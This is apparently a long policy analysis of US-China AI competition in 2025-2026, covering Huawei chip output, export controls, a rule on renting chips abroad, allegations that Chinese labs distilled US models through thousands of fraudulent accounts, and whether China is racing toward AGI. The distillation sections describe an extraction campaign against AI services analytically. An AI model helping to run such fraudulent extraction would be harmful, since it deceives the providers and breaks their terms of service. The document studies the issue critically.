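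Six months later, by contrast, White House officials had concluded that Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 system performed as well as Nvidia's comparable NVL72, and they expected Huawei's capacity to make 910Cs to rise to "a few million" in 2026. This helped persuade the administration to let Nvidia sell China the H200, a much stronger chip than the H20. If Huawei was about to offer something nearly as good, blocking H200 sales would only lose Nvidia sales to Huawei.

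These details come from a Bloomberg story that the House Select Committee on China (2025) quoted in a letter to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. The committee's chairman, John Moolenaar, objected that CloudMatrix beat Nvidia's system only by using more than five times as many chips. He also pointed out that the 910C's main parts came from Taiwan and South Korea, so its quality was weak evidence of what Chinese factories could do. His claim that Huawei had been quick to present the 910C as a genuine competitor to Nvidia's chips was weaker. In the headline of the Reuters story he cited for it, Huawei's chief executive says the US was exaggerating the company's achievements.

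Kessler's limit of 200,000 Ascends now looks much too low, and the White House's figure too high. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei made 800,000 Ascends in 2025. Kessler may have been counting only chips with Chinese-made dies, since Huawei had obtained nearly three million dies from Taiwan's TSMC through a shell company. But Chinese developers could use chips with TSMC dies just as well, so his limit understated how many they could get. For 2026, Epoch AI expects Huawei to make only about 430,000 910Cs.

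Each error favored the policy its author was defending. Reasonable guesses about yield and wafers can produce either number, so this isn't evidence of bad faith, but it is a good reason to ask officials for their assumptions along with their totals.

Huang went further than the White House, saying China was "nanoseconds behind" in chipmaking, according to ChinaTalk's *AI Hardware Net Assessment*. By Epoch AI's figures, the Ascend 950 has about half the 8-bit speed of the H100, which came out in 2022, so Huawei is about four years behind. Huawei is good at connecting large numbers of weak chips, so Huang's claim is more defensible for whole systems. The best version of the 950 may also match Nvidia's B300 in memory speed per dollar, but neither strength comes close to justifying his claim.

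### Did DeepSeek show that the controls had failed?

In January 2025, many people thought DeepSeek's success showed that US export controls had failed, and some added that scarcity had made its engineers more efficient. Defenders of the controls replied that DeepSeek had bought its chips legally, which is true of the H800s it said it used for V3 and R1. But those chips were legal because of a gap in the October 2022 rules, which covered chips that combined fast arithmetic with fast connections. Nvidia slowed down the connections and kept selling. Chinese customers bought about 116,000 H800s before Washington closed the gap a year later, some 57 times as many as DeepSeek used for V3. CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race* concluded that DeepSeek's success partly reflected failures in how Washington first carried out the controls.

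The defenders also argue that controls take time to work. This is plausible because chips last for years, so a company that has just stocked up doesn't feel a ban until its rivals move to faster ones. But without a deadline, defenders can always ask for another year. Sam Bresnick's estimate in early 2025 was more useful because he gave a limit of a year or two, so late 2026 is a fair time to check it.

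The claim that scarcity made DeepSeek efficient is partly right, since its engineers had to work around the slow connections between H800 chips. But their largest saving in computation came from the mixture-of-experts design, which would have been worth using with any chips. American companies could also read DeepSeek's papers and apply the same methods to far more hardware. Efficiency helped DeepSeek stay close to them, but that doesn't mean it would have done worse with more chips.

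Brookings' *How overly aggressive bans on AI chip exports to China can backfire* makes a stronger argument about the long run, that bans encourage China to improve its own chips, which Huawei could then sell around the world. It argues that the US should sell China capable chips but keep back the best ones. Feith answers that China came to dominate solar panels, batteries and electric vehicles without comparable US controls. That shows Beijing would pursue self-reliance anyway, but controls could still speed it up. Epoch AI describes how this could happen when Chinese labs that can't get Nvidia chips have to use Huawei's and so find the faults in its software.

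### What happened after DeepSeek

By 2026, Chinese labs seemed to be short of chips. Feith told senators that leaders at Alibaba, Tencent and DeepSeek had publicly described limited access to advanced chips as a major constraint. Companies have reasons to complain, such as getting subsidies or looser rules, so what they do is better evidence. Buyers on the black market were paying up to twice the normal price. According to Epoch AI, DeepSeek tried to train a model called R2 on Huawei's Ascend chips but couldn't complete a training run, even after Huawei sent engineers to help, and went back to Nvidia. DeepSeek may have used Huawei's chips more for V4. Reuters reported that some of the model's training ran on them, but Cunningham notes that Huawei didn't specify which stage.

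Despite the shortage of computing power, the best Chinese models stayed within about four to eight months of the American frontier for most of 2026. The lag might have been shorter without the controls, but there is no way to observe that.

The US also kept changing the rules. It blocked the H20 in April 2025, allowed it again in July and announced in December that it would approve the H200. In January 2026, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which Kessler runs, replaced a presumption of refusal with case-by-case review for chips of that class. The rule, *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), also limits shipments of a product to China to half the volume sold for use in the US. Matt Pottinger, a former deputy national security adviser, told a House hearing that the sales would "supercharge" China's military modernization,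 according to The Star's *Trump administration faces backlash over Nvidia H200 AI chip sales to China* (2026).

An H200 is worth about one H100e, so 880,000 of them would equal Huawei's expected production for 2026. But China had received none by April, and officials first confirmed at a hearing on July 14 that shipments had begun, according to Legis1. Beijing probably caused some of the delay, as it had also restricted imports of the H20 after Washington allowed them. Chinese companies are desperate for chips, but Feith suggests that some officials wanted to force Chinese labs to use Huawei's, and that others were holding out for Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips or already getting better ones by other means.

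One of those means was buying through foreign subsidiaries. In January 2025, the Biden administration had made a license requirement for Chinese companies' overseas branches part of a broader rule, which the Trump administration stopped enforcing that May. Feith believes Chinese subsidiaries in countries such as Malaysia then bought Blackwells for months. On May 31, 2026, BIS announced that the requirement still applied. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) treats the announcement as confirming a rule that had been in force since 2023.

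For most of the period after DeepSeek's breakthrough, Chinese companies could rent the best American chips abroad, and some could apparently buy them there. Gaps this large make it hard to conclude either that strict controls failed or that the controls deserve credit for the American lead.

### The November 2026 rule

The US government moved to close the rental gap in November. BIS (2026) said the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written the new rule, which is unusual for an export control. *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole* (Dille, 2026) called it the first policy response to a scandal involving Huang, by then Nvidia's former chief executive.

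The rule took effect on November 19. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), exporters need a license to send advanced chips anywhere in the world if they know that a data center will use them to provide "significant" computing power to Chinese-headquartered companies. The rule also generally requires licenses for shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, but excludes qualifying American companies operating there.

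"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, a government measure of chip speed. Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* equates 790 million units with about 50,000 high-end chips, so the new limit is about 760 chips. DeepSeek used nearly three times as many to train V3. Tencent's Osaka contract is about 50 times the limit. Customers can't avoid the limit simply by dividing their work among several sites, because the government counts linked data centers together.

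If the rule ended all renting, ChinaTalk's total would fall from 2.8 million H100e to 1.8 million. Some renting will probably continue, because the government may grant licenses and some customers will hide who they are.

The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reported a week later that Moonshot expects to go a year or more between major releases, up from six months, if it loses all access to overseas computing. Z.ai had planned to release GLM-5.5 in November, but the model was already behind schedule, partly because American labs had become better at preventing distillation. The new rule could delay it until the first quarter of 2027 or later.

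A longer interval between releases would increase Moonshot's average lag even if each new model came out no further behind the frontier than before. Suppose each model is five months behind at release and the frontier advances steadily. With a release every six months, Moonshot's best model is 11 months behind just before its successor appears, and eight months behind on average. With a release every year, the average rises to 11 months. China's overall lag would grow less, because other Chinese labs release models in between.

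The report relies on anonymous sources, and Moonshot's estimate assumes a complete cutoff. Chinese labs may also find ways to adapt. On November 23, Z.ai released GLM-5.4, which has 750 billion parameters and, according to the company, performs as well as models three or four times its size.

Data centers seem to have taken the rule seriously. Some in Asia began looking for American customers to replace Chinese ones. The price of renting a B300 also fell 7 percent between the end of October and November 24, to $7.19 an hour, though that could have other causes. Data centers that already serve large Chinese customers have until February 17, 2027, to get a license or risk losing access to future exports, so the rule's full effect on Chinese models won't be visible until after that.

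## The charge that Chinese progress is copied from US models

In 2026, Chinese labs stayed about four to eight months behind the best American models with roughly a seventh of the computing power. Many American officials and executives say this is largely because Chinese developers train their models on the outputs of American ones, a practice called distillation.

The charge combines three claims: that Chinese companies queried American models on a large scale, that this broke contracts or laws, and that the answers explain why Chinese models are so good. American companies have strong evidence of the querying, but nobody outside the Chinese labs has good evidence of how much it helped.

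### From OpenAI's complaint to the September advisory

In January 2025, OpenAI said that DeepSeek had trained on the outputs of OpenAI's models, and David Sacks, the White House AI adviser, said there was "substantial evidence" of this. According to Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China’s AI Distillation Campaigns*, Microsoft's security researchers had noticed people allegedly linked to DeepSeek taking large amounts of data from OpenAI's service in 2024. The public saw little of this evidence.

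American companies gave more detail in February 2026. OpenAI wrote to the House Select Committee on China about "ongoing attempts by DeepSeek" to distill American models, according to Defense One (2026). Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and another Chinese lab, MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models.

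| Company | Exchanges with Claude | Share | Estimated tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | 0.9% | 1.5 to 3.75 billion |
| Moonshot | 3.4 million | 20.5% | 34 to 85 billion |
| MiniMax | 13 million | 78.5% | 130 to 325 billion |

The token estimates assume 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange, a range suggested in *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, from the newsletter Interconnects. Its writer, Nathan Lambert, builds open models at the Allen Institute for AI. DeepSeek, by far the best known of the three companies, accounted for less than 1 percent of the exchanges.

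The White House took up the charge on April 23 in a memorandum by Michael Kratsios, its science and technology director. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) noted that President Trump was due to visit Beijing the next month. Kratsios named no companies, but a State Department cable soon named the same three companies that Anthropic had, according to TechRadar. In June, Anthropic told the Senate that Alibaba had used about 25,000 fraudulent accounts, Caixin Global reported. In July, the month Moonshot announced Kimi K3, Kratsios accused the company of distilling Anthropic's Fable model, according to Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn*.

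The NSA, the FBI and CISA, the government's cybersecurity agency, made the most sweeping version of the charge on September 8, 2026, in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies*. They accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of extracting billions of tokens since at least late 2024, and called distillation "the core—not merely a supplement" of the companies' development strategy. They said the Chinese government was "likely" aware of it. CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models* reported that Beijing tacitly encourages the practice but does not direct it.

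### Did the querying happen?

Chinese labs have almost certainly copied from US models. Anthropic, which can see who uses its models and what they ask, said it had traced DeepSeek's accounts to specific researchers and matched Moonshot's to the public profiles of senior staff. It caught MiniMax while the company was still training a model, and the timing fitted MiniMax's published product plans. When Anthropic released a new Claude model, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours.

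Outsiders can't inspect Anthropic's records, and Anthropic competes with those it accuses. But OpenAI and Google reported similar activity on their own services, and it would be risky for Anthropic to invent details that the accused could disprove.

What the models say about themselves is weaker evidence. Some Chinese models have told users that they are Claude. Lambert's *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives* attributes this to training on Claude's outputs, but a developer could also pick up some of that text by accident, because the web contains many AI-written pages. According to The Slop, a minor news site, DeepSeek gave this kind of explanation for V3, saying that it had gathered the model's data from the web and had not intentionally used synthetic data from OpenAI. That may be true of V3, but it doesn't answer Anthropic's later accusation about Claude.

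Copying a model's weights would be a more serious theft because it would give the thief the whole model. The University of Virginia's *Deeper Questions Raised by DeepSeek* considered this unlikely in DeepSeek's case, although outsiders could not rule it out.

### Contracts and laws

If the companies' account is right, the Chinese labs broke their contracts. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member who leads a technology policy center at Georgetown University, said in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary* (Toner, 2026) that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had all found the labs violating their terms of service by using the models' answers to train competing products. Anthropic also doesn't sell access to Claude in China.

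It is less clear that they broke the law. Fortune (2026) wrote that Anthropic alleged violations of "corporate law", but the passage it quoted mentions only terms of service and regional restrictions. A trade secret case would be difficult because Anthropic sells Claude's answers to anyone who follows its rules. Toner thought such a case might be possible if a lab used distillation to recreate a competitor's training data. Just Security considers computer fraud law a better fit because the accounts were fraudulent, but doubts that American prosecutors could do much to people in China.

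A Chinese intellectual property specialist told Caixin Global that American companies had lobbied instead of suing because neither country's law clearly defines distillation. Congress may change that. In April the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a bill that would create a public list of offenders and authorize sanctions against them, according to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*.

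Critics also accuse the American labs of hypocrisy. In 2025, Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit by authors who alleged that it had downloaded their books from pirate libraries. The case makes it harder to sympathize with the company, but it isn't evidence about whether Moonshot used fraudulent accounts.

### What a lab gains from another model's answers

After a model learns to predict text, developers often train it to imitate good answers before starting reinforcement learning. Distillation helps most with this imitation stage. For example, a lab with no experience in advanced physics can collect a stronger model's solutions and quickly give its own model a reasonable start. Lambert puts a typical imitation dataset at around a million questions with high-quality answers. By that standard, MiniMax's 13 million exchanges were a major effort, and DeepSeek's 150,000 were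 a small experiment. Lambert thought a small team at DeepSeek might have run it without most of the company knowing.

Reinforcement learning is harder to copy because a model has to learn from its own attempts, and generating those attempts takes most of the computing power. Lambert therefore argues that distillation matters less than it used to, because labs now get more of their models' ability from reinforcement learning. DeepSeek's R1-Zero, for example, needed no teacher model because software checked its answers during reinforcement learning.

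CNAS's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026) disagrees. Software can check a sum, but judging whether a model has correctly rewritten a large program may take another very capable model. A lab could use an American model as the judge, and Anthropic says DeepSeek used Claude to grade answers. Lambert replies that the number of exchanges was small and that using the best American models as judges at scale would cost too much. He is probably right about DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges, but his argument is weaker for a company willing to pay for millions of them.

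Distillation also saves chips, since the American company's computers generate the answers. Anthropic argues that large-scale extraction requires advanced chips, so distillation strengthens the case for export controls. But training on the answers takes few chips. At the pace of V3's training, DeepSeek's 2,048 chips could have processed all 400 billion tokens in Lambert's highest estimate in about a day and a half. The rest of a model's training takes far more chips, and export controls limit that training whether or not the lab distills.

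### Does copying explain the models' ability?

Anthropic wrote that Chinese labs' advances depend "in significant part" on what they extract from American models. Klein, an Anthropic representative, told Fox News that the gains were "meaningful" and "substantial" but that the company couldn't quantify them precisely. Anthropic has records of the labs' questions but not of how the labs used the answers.

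CNAS makes the best case that distillation helps Chinese AI companies. It argues that capable companies in a fiercely competitive market would be making "a remarkable strategic error" if they spent so much effort on something useless. A Fudan University researcher it cites urged Chinese companies to stop relying on "shortcuts", and in Epoch AI tests it also cites, distillation improved models' scores on particular benchmarks. CNAS adds that China has few companies that sell expert-written training data, so its labs may be getting the equivalent from American models.

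These are good reasons to think that distillation helps, but a company will also pay to save a few weeks. The argument is strongest for MiniMax, which did most of the querying Anthropic found. Yet the Chinese models that caused the most alarm in Washington came from DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai. If copying were the main source of ability, MiniMax might be expected to lead them. But the others may have done more of their copying elsewhere, since Anthropic could report only what it detected on its own service.

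CNAS also compares the extracted text with the 6.4 billion tokens that Epoch AI estimates DeepSeek used for R1's imitation training. A third of the extracted text would far exceed that estimate, but by Lambert's method DeepSeek got at most 3.75 billion tokens, and Anthropic's report doesn't show that any of them went into R1.

The skeptics include people with quite different interests. Toner told senators that distillation was unlikely to be the "sole—or even primary" reason Chinese labs could follow American ones so quickly, though the public evidence left its importance unclear. Lambert called it useful but not crucial. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (Beren, 2026) argues that answers from frontier models give a lab an efficient start on reasoning, but that losing them wouldn't massively hamper Chinese developers. Even Kratsios conceded that models built this way "do not replicate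 the full performance of the original", according to Asia Times, though he complained that they appear to match it at a fraction of the cost.

Settling the charge would require training the same Chinese model twice, with and without the distilled data. CNAS acknowledges that outsiders have neither the model nor the data, and that the experiment would cost hundreds of millions of dollars.

### The agencies' "core" claim

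NSA, CISA and FBI inferred from the "sheer scale" and sophistication of the campaigns that distillation was the core of the companies' work, but this doesn't follow. Although scale shows how much the companies wanted the answers, "billions of tokens" is a small fraction of the 14.8 trillion on which DeepSeek trained V3. Distilled tokens are probably much more valuable than ordinary web pages, so they could still have been important. To show that they were the core of the work, the agencies needed evidence about results, such as internal tests showing how much worse a model was without the data. They may have such evidence in secret, but they didn't give it as their reason.

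The details about DeepSeek are also confused. The agencies list 12 American models that DeepSeek distilled "to train their R1 and V3 models" between late 2024 and mid-2025. At least eight of them, including GPT-5, Grok 4 and four versions of Claude, came out after R1's release in January 2025. Claude Sonnet 4.5 came out in September 2025, after the stated period. The agencies may have meant later updates of R1 and V3, but then the list is weak evidence about the models that caused the DeepSeek shock. It also leaves out OpenAI's o1, the reasoning model that R1 matched and the most obvious one to copy.

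The agencies call DeepSeek's $5.6 million training cost "misleading" because it excludes the true cost of the distilled data. This is a fair criticism of people who treated the figure as the full cost, but DeepSeek had not done so. The data would not have been very expensive. At OpenAI's o1 price of $60 per million tokens, as much text as R1's whole imitation dataset would have cost about $384,000. If the agencies meant what American companies had spent developing the models, that sum is much larger, but DeepSeek would never have paid it.

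The agencies make a more specific charge against Moonshot, that it used "significant" data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. Lambert thinks Fable 5 probably had no impact on K3, given the timing. He hasn't seen Anthropic's records, so he can't rule out that Moonshot collected the data, but "significant" is too vague to establish how much there was or how it affected K3. The agencies' list for Moonshot also includes a small GPT model that OpenAI lets anyone download, so not every item on it is evidence of wrongdoing.

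K3's test results fit the accusation, but they could also reflect a sensible choice of priorities. Anthropic had said that Moonshot was targeting Claude's skill at coding, computer vision and agent tasks, and K3 was strong in those areas and much weaker at hard mathematics and hacking. A company with limited chips might concentrate on coding and agents anyway because customers pay for them. CNAS makes the same point about Chinese models in general, which do well in science and programming and worse in abstract reasoning.

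### The Chinese reply, and borrowing in the other direction

The Chinese embassy in Washington called the April charge "pure slander", according to PC Gamer. Fudan University's *America’s “Adversarial Distillation” Crackdown and the Politics of Global AI Innovation* (2026) gives a more detailed reply. It argues that distillation is ordinary practice and that Americans use the issue to avoid admitting that Chinese labs innovate.

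Distillation is common, though that doesn't excuse the fraudulent accounts. Google uses it to make its Gemini Flash models, and academics at Stanford and Berkeley built well-known early models using text from OpenAI's models. In July, Nvidia, Meta, Microsoft, Dell and Hugging Face signed a letter urging policymakers not to confuse legitimate distillation with unauthorized extraction. Some of the signatories profit when more companies can build models, but the distinction is sound, and Anthropic and the agencies also accept it.

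The Fudan article is stronger on innovation. A model's answers don't reveal how its developer arranged the network or programmed the chips, so distillation doesn't easily explain DeepSeek's compressed attention memory, which SemiAnalysis considered a real advance. However, the article wrongly credits DeepSeek with the mixture-of-experts design, a much older idea that DeepSeek only improved.

American companies learn from Chinese models too. Anysphere built Composer 2, a model for its Cursor programming tool, on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. The Fudan article counts this as distillation, but Anysphere adapted weights that Moonshot had published. Sequoia Capital's *America's Open-Model Paradox* gives a better example, in which Thinking Machines, an American lab, used text generated by K2.5 to start the imitation training of its own model, Inkling. If Moonshot trained K2.5 on Claude's answers, some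 of what Thinking Machines learned may have come indirectly from Anthropic, another American company.

A distilled model can outperform its teacher. Lambert notes that Anthropic's mid-sized Sonnet was once better than its larger Opus, and he thinks the company had distilled Sonnet partly from Opus. This is possible because a developer can keep only the teacher's best answers, combine several teachers and then improve the model with reinforcement learning. K3's win over Fable 5 at building web pages therefore did not prove that Moonshot had trained K3 without using Claude. American labs also cannot assume that a company that copies from them will always stay behind.

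### What the late Z.ai model shows

Late in 2026, American labs' improved defenses against distillation provided a partial natural experiment. If Chinese labs depend on the outputs of American models, their progress should slow when they lose access to those outputs. Z.ai is a good test case because the agencies say it had distilled billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 by the middle of the year.

Z.ai missed its November target for GLM-5.5, and The Business Times presented the delay as a sign that the defenses had slowed Chinese development. Two people confirmed the delay, but only one attributed it even "partly" to the defenses.

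The delay could have other causes. GLM-5.5 was designed to have about 3 trillion parameters, four times as many as GLM-5.4, and companies often miss deadlines on models much larger than any they have trained before. Z.ai has also been on the Commerce Department's Entity List since January 2025, which makes it harder for the company to get American chips. The new rule on renting chips abroad can't have caused the original delay, but it could cause further delay. An insider might also prefer to blame American defenses rather than the company's own engineers.

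If the source is right, distillation was useful enough that losing some of it disrupted a flagship model. But Z.ai kept working on GLM-5.5, which it had hoped to finish training by the end of the year, and released the smaller GLM-5.4 in the meantime. GLM-5.4 may have benefited from answers collected earlier, so its release doesn't show that Z.ai can manage without them. A delay of a month or two suggests that distillation is a valuable shortcut but less important than the agencies claimed.

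This agrees with a prediction in Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* that a complete cutoff would be a temporary setback and would hurt independent labs more than large technology companies with their own data. Analysts could test this by checking whether Z.ai and Moonshot fall further behind in 2027 while ByteDance does not. But the chip rule took effect in the same month as the reported delay, and it may also hurt smaller labs more. If they do fall behind, it will be hard to tell which policy was responsible.

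### Follower or rival

Whether Chinese labs copy US models affects how to interpret the four-to-eight-month gap. If they mostly copy, they need an American model to exist before they can match it, and American companies could slow them down by guarding their models better. If their progress is mostly home-grown, they would keep improving without American help and might eventually take the lead.

The length of the gap between US and Chinese models can't show whether Chinese labs copied. R1 came out about four months after o1, which is enough time to collect another model's answers and train on them, but also enough for a good lab to work out its own method once OpenAI had shown that reasoning models were possible. Labs can follow by reading papers, hiring people and trying ideas that have worked elsewhere. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* argues that labs with the most computing power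 tend to make the major discoveries, because they can run more experiments, and that labs with less tend to replicate them. Chinese labs could therefore remain followers even if they never distilled another American model.

Officials who conclude that Chinese labs must be stealing because they follow US labs might expect too much from blocking distillation, since Chinese labs have other ways to catch up. They might also dismiss original Chinese work, as many Americans did before January 2025. Toner warned senators against basing policy on the assumption that Chinese advances come only from theft.

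If a Chinese lab introduced a major new kind of model before any American lab, that would be better evidence of a rival, because there would be no American model to copy. Chinese labs have made original advances in efficiency, but American labs were first with ChatGPT and reasoning models.

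## Whether China is trying to build AGI first

A lab close behind the leader may want to overtake it, or may be content to sell cheaper versions of its inventions. The lag between Chinese and American models therefore can't show what anyone in China is aiming for.

The claim that China is racing to build AGI first has three parts: Chinese leaders think AGI is possible fairly soon, they want it before the United States has it, and they are committing the money and chips to get it. Most of the evidence bears on only one of these parts.

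### The American case

The first recommendation in the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *2024 Report to Congress* was that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI. All twelve commissioners approved the report, which came out two months before the DeepSeek shock. They wanted long-term contracts for AI, cloud and data center companies, and a priority rating so that suppliers would fill the project's orders first. One commissioner, Jacob Helberg, told Reuters that China was "racing towards AGI".

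Little in the report supports Helberg. In their key findings on AI, the commissioners judged that the United States led in models and computing power, and that it and its partners led in advanced chips. They described Chinese efforts to build advanced models and to use AI in the military, but no Chinese project to build AGI.

After the DeepSeek shock, another commissioner, Michael Kuiken, defended the idea on different grounds in Axios' *U.S.-China commission pushes race to AGI* (2025). Kuiken had told colleagues to assume that China could surprise them at any time, and not to count on the intelligence agencies for a warning. His argument supports the idea as a precaution, even if China isn't racing yet. But an American crash program could persuade Beijing to start one.

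Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, had made a fuller argument in June 2024 in "The Free World Must Prevail," a chapter of *Situational Awareness*. He argued that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any person, would give its owner a decisive military advantage, even over a country with nuclear weapons. He compared a lead of one to three years to the technological advantage that let an American-led coalition defeat Iraq's army in a 100-hour ground war in 1991.

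Aschenbrenner wrote that he did not know the Chinese Communist Party's intentions, and he did not say that China was already racing to build AGI. He expected "extraordinary efforts" once the party recognized AGI's importance, which he thought would happen as AI began to automate software engineering, AI revenue soared and companies started building trillion-dollar data centers. China could then compete by building power plants and data centers faster than Americans could, and by stealing American labs' methods or finished models.

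Aschenbrenner's forecast is more useful than Helberg's claim because it includes triggers that people can watch for. The spending trigger has partly occurred. According to Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races*, the four largest American cloud companies announced $650 billion in AI spending for 2026. If the forecast is right, signs of a Chinese response should already be appearing.

Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) has looked for direct evidence that China is trying to build AGI. In one study, CSET searched for Chinese papers from 2018 to 2022 on a dozen topics it considered steps toward AGI, such as reasoning, memory and robots that learn from their surroundings. It identified 850 papers by more than 2,000 authors and concluded that China's claims to be working toward AGI were genuine.

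The papers show that many Chinese scientists work on these problems. They can't show how much of a priority the work is, because the researchers who collected them deliberately left out thousands of papers on self-driving cars, drones, facial recognition and other routine uses. Scientists in many countries also study reasoning and memory, so even many papers on those subjects are weak evidence of a national plan.

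*Wuhan's AI Development* (Hannas, Chang and Chou, 2025), a later CSET paper, went further. It said that DeepSeek's success confirmed that China and the United States were in a race to build AGI, and that China's national government shared the goal. Its main example is Wuhan, where two state-backed groups are trying to develop AI that learns from the real world instead of from a fixed collection of text. One group is putting AI into the city's factories, laboratories and businesses. The other has built a "large-scale social simulator", a virtual society that officials could use to test policies, watch crowd movements and get early warning of trouble. The developers hope that AI exposed to so much human activity will eventually become AGI.

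The simulator's chief scientist, Zhu Songchun, was a professor at the University of California, Los Angeles, before moving back to China. He also directs a Beijing institute that hosts the country's National Key Laboratory of General Artificial Intelligence. This is good evidence that the Chinese state pays some scientists to work on AGI in roughly the American sense.

The Wuhan project is much weaker evidence of a race. In September 2024, the computing center that runs the project's main model had a capacity of 400 petaflops. If officials were counting 16-bit arithmetic, that equals about 400 Nvidia H100s, or a fifth of the computing power DeepSeek used to train V3. Zhu's approach may need less computing power, since its slogan is "small data, big tasks". But none of the Chinese models that alarmed Washington in 2025 and 2026 came from Wuhan.

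### The policy texts

In 2017 China's State Council issued a plan to make the country the world's primary AI innovation center by 2030, a date US intelligence agencies have repeated ever since. CSET reads the plan as announcing that China intends to build AGI, because it names general AI as a key to leading the field. But the plan's target of an industry worth 1 trillion yuan, or about $140 billion, though ambitious for an industry, is very small for a technology that could do most human work.

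In early 2025, ChinaTalk presented the dispute as a debate between a Believer, who thinks China is racing to AGI, and a Skeptic. The Skeptic points out that the government spent only about $300 million on its "AI megaproject" and divided the money among dozens of small research projects. Officials at the time were more interested in facial recognition, self-driving cars and factory automation.

In the spring of 2023, a few months after ChatGPT came out, the Politburo, the party's top leadership body, first called for developing *tongyong rengong zhineng*, which can mean either AGI or just general-purpose AI. This is the best text for the Believer, who argues that the leaders must have discussed human-level AI because everyone was talking about it at the time. But a later article in People's Daily, the party's newspaper, explained the term as AI that can do many kinds of tasks, in contrast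 to specialized AI. The industry ministry then offered funding for "AGI" in a program that also covered the metaverse. The projects were to build data centers with 1,024 chips each, half as many as DeepSeek used for V3.

Newer Chinese policy documents are mostly about adoption. In August 2025 the State Council issued guidelines for its "AI Plus" initiative, which aims to put AI into manufacturing, science, health care and other fields. They set a target of more than 70 percent adoption for AI agents and smart devices by 2027, and more than 90 percent by 2030. Officials can be held to these targets, and no comparable target exists for AGI.

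The five-year plan that China's parliament approved in March 2026 also focuses on AI Plus, according to Chatham House's *Same engine, new fuel*. But *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement*, a ChinaTalk essay by Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab, quotes the plan's instruction to "explore pathways toward the development of" *tongyong rengong zhineng*. The term can mean either artificial general intelligence or general-purpose AI. The plan's next sentence also uses *tongyong*, for "general-purpose large models" such as those behind ChatGPT, so a translator could choose the weaker meaning in both places.

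The stronger meaning seems more likely here, because China already had general-purpose models in 2026 and would not need to explore pathways to them. The line is probably evidence that Beijing considers AGI worth researching. But "explore" is a mild word in a document that sets firm goals for other things, and the same sentence also encourages work on robots, agents and swarms.

### What the companies want

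Chinese founders are much more direct. Liang Wenfeng of DeepSeek said, "Our destination is AGI." Yang Zhilin of Moonshot called AGI the only meaningful thing to do in the next ten years.

Liang said more in the leaked transcript of his May 2026 meeting with investors. DeepSeek has not confirmed it, according to EconoTimes' *DeepSeek Transcript Puts Continual Learning at Center of AI Research* (2026), but a Chinese newspaper reported that one of the investing institutions had verified it. In the transcript, Liang describes AGI as the company's only main line of work and everything it sells as a by-product. He expects agents to come next, after reasoning models, followed by "continual learning", in which a model keeps learning on the job as an employee does. After that, he thinks models could develop their own successors, with robots coming last.

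Liang therefore wants AGI, but he didn't tell the investors that he had to be first. According to a Chinese news site's excerpts, 凤凰网科技's *梁文锋3万字融资会议实录（金句版）* (2026), he put DeepSeek 12 to 18 months behind the United States. He hoped to narrow the gap to six months and then three, according to a Hangzhou newspaper report, 林's *梁文锋与投资人4小时闭门会内容流出 AGI才是目标 不急着现在抢芝麻* (2026). He also promised to keep publishing DeepSeek's best models and said that anyone who tried to monopolize the benefits of AI would be left behind by history. His staff rarely work overtime. If Liang thought that the first country to build AGI would dominate the rest, he would be unlikely to plan to give it away, although he could change his mind or the government could overrule him.

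Eddie Wu, the chief executive of Alibaba, has also called AGI his company's ultimate goal. His definition is looser, requiring AI to perform more than 80 percent of human capabilities. His reasoning is commercial, in that about half of the world's economic output goes to wages, so a company that could replace most human work would create the world's largest industry.

Other executives are less convinced. Robin Li of Baidu has said that today's best AI is far from AGI and that nobody knows how to get there. "AGI" has also become a business buzzword in China. In *Inside China's Giant AGI Wiki*, Qian describes an "AGI Bar" in Shanghai where the joke is that the place is full of bubbles. Qian advises anyone who asks whether China takes AGI seriously to specify what they mean by "AGI" and whom they mean by "China".

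By late 2026 the serious Chinese labs were talking about AI that improves itself. In the LessWrong post *Trump on superintelligence*, jacquesthibs (2026) reported that Zhipu wanted its next model to be "fully self-training" and that Tencent's chief AI scientist had called self-improving AI "a very plain idea". jacquesthibs has the impression that Chinese companies expect AGI but not superintelligence. If that's right, they are pursuing something valuable but don't expect it to bring the overwhelming military advantage that Aschenbrenner described.

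### Money and chips

Spending should be a better guide to whether China is trying to build AGI first than stated goals, which anyone can announce. In early 2025 Alibaba promised to spend about $52 billion on computing over three years, or roughly $17.5 billion a year. Amazon alone spent $77.8 billion in 2024. The Bank of China announced a program worth about $28 billion a year, but it covered robots, drones, biotechnology and new materials as well as AI models and chips.

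ChinaTalk's Believer replies that Chinese companies would build bigger data centers if the United States let them buy the chips. This is a good objection, because the best Chinese labs were short of chips in 2026, so their modest spending doesn't show that they lacked ambition.

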